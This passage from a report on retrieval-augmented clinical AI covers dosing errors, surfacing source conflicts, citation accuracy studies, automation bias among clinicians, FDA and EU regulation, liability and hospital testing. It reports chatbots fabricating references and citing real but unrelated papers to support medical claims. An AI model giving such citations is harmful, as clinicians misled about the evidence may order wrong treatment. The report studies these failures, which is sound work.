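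The remaining error, 10 mg, is a real dose, but only for the first week after a new clot, so the software needs the reason for the prescription to catch it. Drugs dosed by weight have no short list of allowed doses, so the software can check only a range per kilogram. A limit that is too strict also blocks the correct dose for the rare patient who needs an unusual one. Whoever sets the limits should take them from a source other than the one the system searches, because otherwise a misprint in that source also becomes the limit.

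### Showing the disagreement

The last remedy is to show the doctor that the sources conflict. The system must be designed to do this, because the doctor cannot tell from a finished answer whether it came from the passage or from the model's memory. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes five steps: get the answer that the passage implies, get the model's own answer, compare them, find the statement on which they differ, and then resolve the conflict.

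The order matters because a model that reads the passage first tends to repeat it. Pham Van and Tran tested this on general-knowledge questions that their Qwen model could answer alone. When given a wrong passage, the model answered only 8.2% correctly. When it wrote down what it knew before reading the passage, it answered 67.0% correctly. Their system can then state both answers, or choose one using a confidence score and an estimate of how often the source is right. The confidence scores did not transfer well to *ClashEval*, where they averaged 0.49 for answers that were right only 18% of the time. A hospital would therefore have to check such scores on its own questions before relying on them.

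The system should show only the disagreements that would change what the doctor does. Showing all of them would make the useful ones hard to find, since about 70% of the interactions in the Emirati study appeared in only one database. Two references that both advise monitoring a patient can share one line, even if one rates the interaction moderate and the other major. For amikacin, the system should show that the advice ranges from a dose every 12 hours to one every few days, and name the reference for each. The doctor can then measure the drug's level in the patient's blood before giving the next dose.

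## Can clinicians catch the errors, and what do regulators require?

Citations, and warnings that two references disagree, help only if the doctor looks at the sources. US regulation relies partly on doctors doing this, because the FDA leaves much clinical software outside its device rules provided that clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation themselves.

### Three ways a citation can fail

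A cited source may not exist, may not support the sentence, or may support the sentence but not apply to the patient. The third error occurs when a system recommends 5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old and cites the kidney passage of the Australian label.

Grounded systems seldom invent sources, because they take their references from documents they have retrieved. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 standard prompts. It found attribution errors in three abstracts but no confirmed fabrications. If the references were independent, the true fabrication rate would be below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. The study checked whether the references existed and what kind of papers they were, but not whether they supported OpenEvidence's claims.

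General chatbots are much worse at citing references that exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that, of 2,736 references the model gave for orthopaedic guidelines, 7.1% were fabricated and only 49.3% were correct in every detail. The most common error, in 37.3% of references, was a wrong PubMed number, which sends the reader to a different paper. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, on neurocritical care, 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, on surgery for a birth defect of the penis, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but only 3 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40. Most of Gemini's were vague mentions of a guideline.

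A citation to a real but irrelevant paper can mislead a doctor more than a citation to an invented one. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* describes an experiment in which researchers told three models, working from memory, to cite a PubMed ID for every claim about a rare disease. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different IDs, of which 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 15.3% to clinically relevant papers. A doctor who looks up one of these IDs and finds a real paper may take that as confirmation without noticing that it concerns another disease. Retrieval reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, more than half of the passages that models cited were irrelevant.

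OpenEvidence, a product that clinicians use, also makes errors of this kind. In a paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*, Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed the literature on the tool and tested it with their own questions about drug treatment. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA, a librarians' association, notes in its *Article of Interest* (2026) that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

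Counting references, as Lotan and colleagues did, could not have detected either mistake, because a study can be genuine, recent and from a good journal and still concern the wrong kind of patient. The Wisconsin team chose the questions to probe the tool's limits, so their examples show that such errors happen but not how often. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools together with other resources.

Whether an answer suits a patient also depends on where the patient lives. Philip and Kurian found that OpenEvidence often answers as if its user practises in the United States, so a Canadian doctor has to state otherwise in the question. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions, naming their location each time. They rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to US searches matched management guidelines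 more closely. The raters also wrote the paper, and 80 ratings is a small sample.

The more useful checks are also harder. Confirming that a paper exists takes seconds. Finding the sentence in it that supports a dose can take minutes, and judging whether it applies requires knowledge of the patient that the answer may not include. The OpenEvidence answers that Lotan and colleagues examined averaged 33 references each, so checking a single answer at one minute per reference would take more than half an hour.

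### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

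Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions and the other suggestions with serious planted errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who saw the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

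That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without help. Wrong AI advice took their accuracy well below that level. According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Showing them the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently help, and it sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

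Specialists have more knowledge with which to reject a model's wrong suggestions, but they also benefit less from its help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians and made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. In the RaDaR trial, physicians with AI help made fewer errors but were more often confident in the ones they made, which suggests a similar risk for general doctors facing rare diseases.

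### Showing the system's uncertainty

A system can display its uncertainty to prompt clinicians to check its output. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Thirty pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference photograph and decided whether to accept or reject the bottle. Each did 100 comparisons alone and 100 with help from an image-recognition program. For half the pharmacists, the program showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. For the rest, it also showed a chart of the probability it assigned to its identification. The program's true accuracy was 98.46%, but the researchers selected cases so that its advice was wrong 21% of the time.

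| Pills in the bottle | Advice | Decisions in each AI group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no uncertainty shown | Correct with AI, uncertainty shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Reject (good advice) | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (bad advice) | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (good advice) | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (bad advice) | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

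The second row matters most for patients because it covers the cases where a person goes home with the wrong drug. The researchers conclude that showing uncertainty protects against advice that leads to this error. But each pharmacist saw only two of these cases, so 83.3% is 25 correct decisions out of 30 and 76.7% is 23. A difference of two decisions is far too small to establish an effect. The evidence for the last row is better, with about 12 more correct decisions out of 240.

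Overall, pharmacists scored 94.2% when the program showed no uncertainty, 93.1% when it did, and 91.3% without help. Most bottles held the right pills, and the uncertainty chart made pharmacists reject more of those. A pharmacy might reasonably accept the slightly lower score, since an unnecessary second look at a bottle does little harm.

The figures also show how good advice has to be before it helps. Let *N* be a person's accuracy alone, *R* their accuracy with right advice and *W* their accuracy with wrong advice. Advice improves decisions only if the share of it that is right exceeds

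$$p^{*}=\frac{N-W}{R-W}.$$

For correctly filled bottles, advice from the program that showed no uncertainty had to be right more than (94.6 − 81.2)/(99.2 − 81.2), or about 74%, of the time to help. It was right in 60 of 76 cases, or 79%, so it helped a little. A hospital can do the same calculation for a dosing tool, but only if it measures how its own clinicians respond to wrong advice.

The cue to question an answer can also come from outside the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They received six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Each rating averaged the scores of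 three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain from a simple addition, but the traffic light works only when the other models detect the error. If a drug reference contains a misprint and all the models rely on it, the light may well be green. Half the cases contained errors, so the physicians also had far more reason to be watchful than they would with a tool that is wrong once in 50 answers.

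These experiments measured final decisions or reasoning scores, not whether anyone opened a source. They also used mammograms, pill photographs and written cases, whereas a retrieval-augmented system would give a cited paragraph. A citation might prompt more checking than a bare suggestion, or it might reassure readers enough that they don't check.

### The US rule on independent review

The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version.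 The guidance is not binding, but developers generally plan with it in mind.

Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, drug labels, guidelines or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgment.
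4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Whether a rare-disease system meets the criterion on signals and patterns depends on the data it reads. The FDA counts a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern, so DeepRare would fail this criterion when it reads an exome. It might pass when it works only from signs and symptoms.

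The third criterion is the difficult one for doses, because a list of treatment options meets it but a specific treatment instruction does not. In 2026 the FDA added that it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this as one of three main changes. Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day for the 82-year-old seems to qualify, because the US label gives no alternative dose. Amikacin for a patient with failing kidneys probably does not, because four references recommend four different schedules.

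To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the required inputs, how the software works and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also flag missing patient data, such as the patient's weight in an apixaban question. Users should have access to the sources, including the date or version of any guideline. In one of the agency's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments is a device because the user can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. A system that shows only abstracts may therefore fail the criterion too.

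Several of the examples that are exempt from regulation refer to the current version of the approved drug label. A system that retrieves the old metformin rule would not match them, even if it clearly displayed its source.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. This is a particular problem for general question-answering tools, because a doctor can ask the same product about arthritis and, an hour later, about an antibiotic dose for a patient in intensive care. Covington also lists AI among the topics the revised guidance doesn't address.

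Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a medical device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The agency has begun to clear products that let patients talk to a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc announced such a clearance in June 2026 and described it as the first. But according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, the FDA's decision summary describes a tool that records blood sugar, meals and symptoms and carries out insulin instructions written entirely by a physician, so the language model does not choose the dose.

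The rules for language models may change. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices, which covers risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes sorting products by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business group, supports that approach but wants it refined. A dosing assistant would probably rank low on independence and high on seriousness. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

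### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess products in class IIa and above before they are sold, so a dosing assistant needs this assessment even if it links every source. Plain search of a medical library is not a device, so a maker may dispute whether its product is one. Many products sold under the older rules have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk class.

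Medical AI that needs this outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight and explicitly mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. OpenEvidence had withdrawn from the EU in April, before the amendment became law.

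### Who answers for an error?

Device rules determine what a maker must do before selling software, but they mostly leave open who pays when a wrong dose harms a patient. In malpractice cases, American courts usually judge clinicians by what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and a clinician who followed a tool's advice without checking it is unlikely to have a complete defence.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The exemption for reviewable software tends to place responsibility on clinicians instead, since it applies only where the clinician makes the final judgment.

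Both sides are partly right, because each can catch errors that the other can't. A doctor can see that a patient passes no urine, while the developer can find out that the knowledge base holds an outdated drug label, which a doctor reading one answer has no practical way to discover. If responsibility followed this division, the developer would answer for errors in retrieving sources and keeping them up to date, and the clinician would answer for advice that doesn't suit the patient, provided that the system displayed the patient details it had assumed.

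European law is moving towards holding software makers liable for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, but generally still has to show that a defect caused the harm. The directive doesn't remove a doctor's own liability under national law.

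### Does the chance to review lead to review?

The American exemption depends on what software is intended to enable, so a developer can meet it by making sources available, even if nobody opens them. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

The agency cites automation bias as a reason for excluding urgent decisions. But people also stop checking when decisions aren't urgent. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were rating mammograms, and the physicians in the ChatGPT trials were working through written cases. Time is also short in ordinary work. Physicians in the OpenEvidence survey typically spent about two minutes comparing two answers, which is enough to open one or two of 33 references.

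The pharmacists are the best evidence for the FDA's position. They caught the mistake about four times in five when the program wrongly approved a bottle, while the least experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice one time in five. The experiments differ in many ways, including how hard the task was and how much trust the researchers had built up beforehand. The pharmacists may have done better partly because they had both photographs in front of them and needed only a few seconds to compare them.

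A dosing system can make its evidence almost as easy to check. For the 82-year-old, it could print the label's rule beside the patient's values: age 82, criterion met; weight 58 kg, criterion met; creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, not met; two of three criteria met, so 2.5 mg. A doctor can quickly check those lines against the chart. The FDA recommends a very similar display, showing how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline, and warns against information overload.

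Reviewing a rare diagnosis is much harder. A doctor who has never seen the suggested disease can confirm that the Orphanet page describes it correctly without being able to tell whether the system missed a better candidate among the thousands it compared. If the source itself is wrong, no display helps, because the answer and the citation agree. The FDA's assumption is reasonable for a short rule applied to visible facts, but weak for a long reference list or a ranking of unfamiliar diseases. Yet software of either kind can qualify for the exemption, in which case the agency does not review its accuracy before clinicians use it.

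### What a hospital can test

A hospital therefore has to do some of this testing itself, and published studies offer limited guidance. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of grounded systems in health care. They found that 140 tested a system only offline, away from clinical work, and 45 included a formal safety evaluation.

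Testing only the final answer makes errors hard to fix. Suppose that a system finds the right passage 90% of the time, uses it correctly 90% of the time, and matches it to the patient 90% of the time. If these steps are independent and all must succeed, it gives a sound answer in about 73% of cases, and that figure alone doesn't identify the weak step. The review recommends evaluating the layers separately, and a hospital could divide the work like this:

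| Layer | Before use | During use | Studies that reported such a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Check whether the search finds the required facts for the hospital's own questions | Record the version and last update of each source | 29.9% |
| Use of evidence | Compare each statement with the passage cited for it | Audit a sample of cited doses | 26.1% |
| Answer | Have pharmacists grade doses against a key agreed in advance | Repeat the same questions after every change | 59.9% (graded by people) |
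| Workflow | Plant wrong cited answers in practice cases and count how many clinicians follow | Track how often clinicians open sources and change doses | 10.8% |

Tests of retrieval should include questions that the sources can't answer and questions on rules that have changed, such as the one for metformin. The hospital needs to see the retrieved passages as well as the final citations, and it is worth writing that access into the contract. For systems built on a knowledge graph, someone should also check the graph, because a wrong link between a variant and a disease affects every later answer that relies on it. Only six of the 27 studies of such systems evaluated how the developers built the graph.

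Checking how an answer uses evidence means splitting it into single statements. For example, "Give 2.5 mg twice a day because the patient is over 80 and weighs under 60 kg" contains a dose and two reasons, and the cited passage may support only some of them. Just 14% of the studies checked evidence statement by statement.

The answer key should name its reference, since the kidney study showed how much a tool's score can depend on the key. Pharmacists should run each question several times and record the lowest, highest and average dose. At least two of them should grade the answers independently. Only 26 of the 94 studies with human graders reported how well the graders agreed. A hospital that uses a language model as a grader should first compare its marks with the pharmacists', because only 15 of the 41 studies that used a model this way reported any safeguard against its bias.

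Only the workflow test measures how often clinicians catch a system's errors. If a system gives a wrong dose in a share *e* of answers, and clinicians catch a share *c* of those, then *e*(1 − *c*) of the answers lead to a wrong order. A tool that is wrong 4% of the time leads to wrong orders 2% of the time if clinicians catch half its errors, and so does a tool that is wrong 2.5% of the time if they catch a fifth. A hospital can estimate *c* safely by using simulated cases in which some of the wrong answers cite real references that don't apply.

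Once the tool is in use, regular sampling finds common errors sooner than rare ones. If 1% of answers contain a serious error and a pharmacist reviews 50 randomly chosen answers a week, the chance of seeing at least one such error is about 39% in the first week and 95% after six weeks. For an error rate of 0.1%, reaching 95% would take more than a year. It makes sense to sample more of the answers about dangerous drugs and about patients with poor kidney function.

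The hospital should also save each answer as the doctor saw it, with its date and references. When Philip and Kurian asked OpenEvidence a question again a month later on the same account, the new answer had ten references that were not in the first. Someone investigating a wrong dose who asks the question again may get a different answer from the one the doctor followed.
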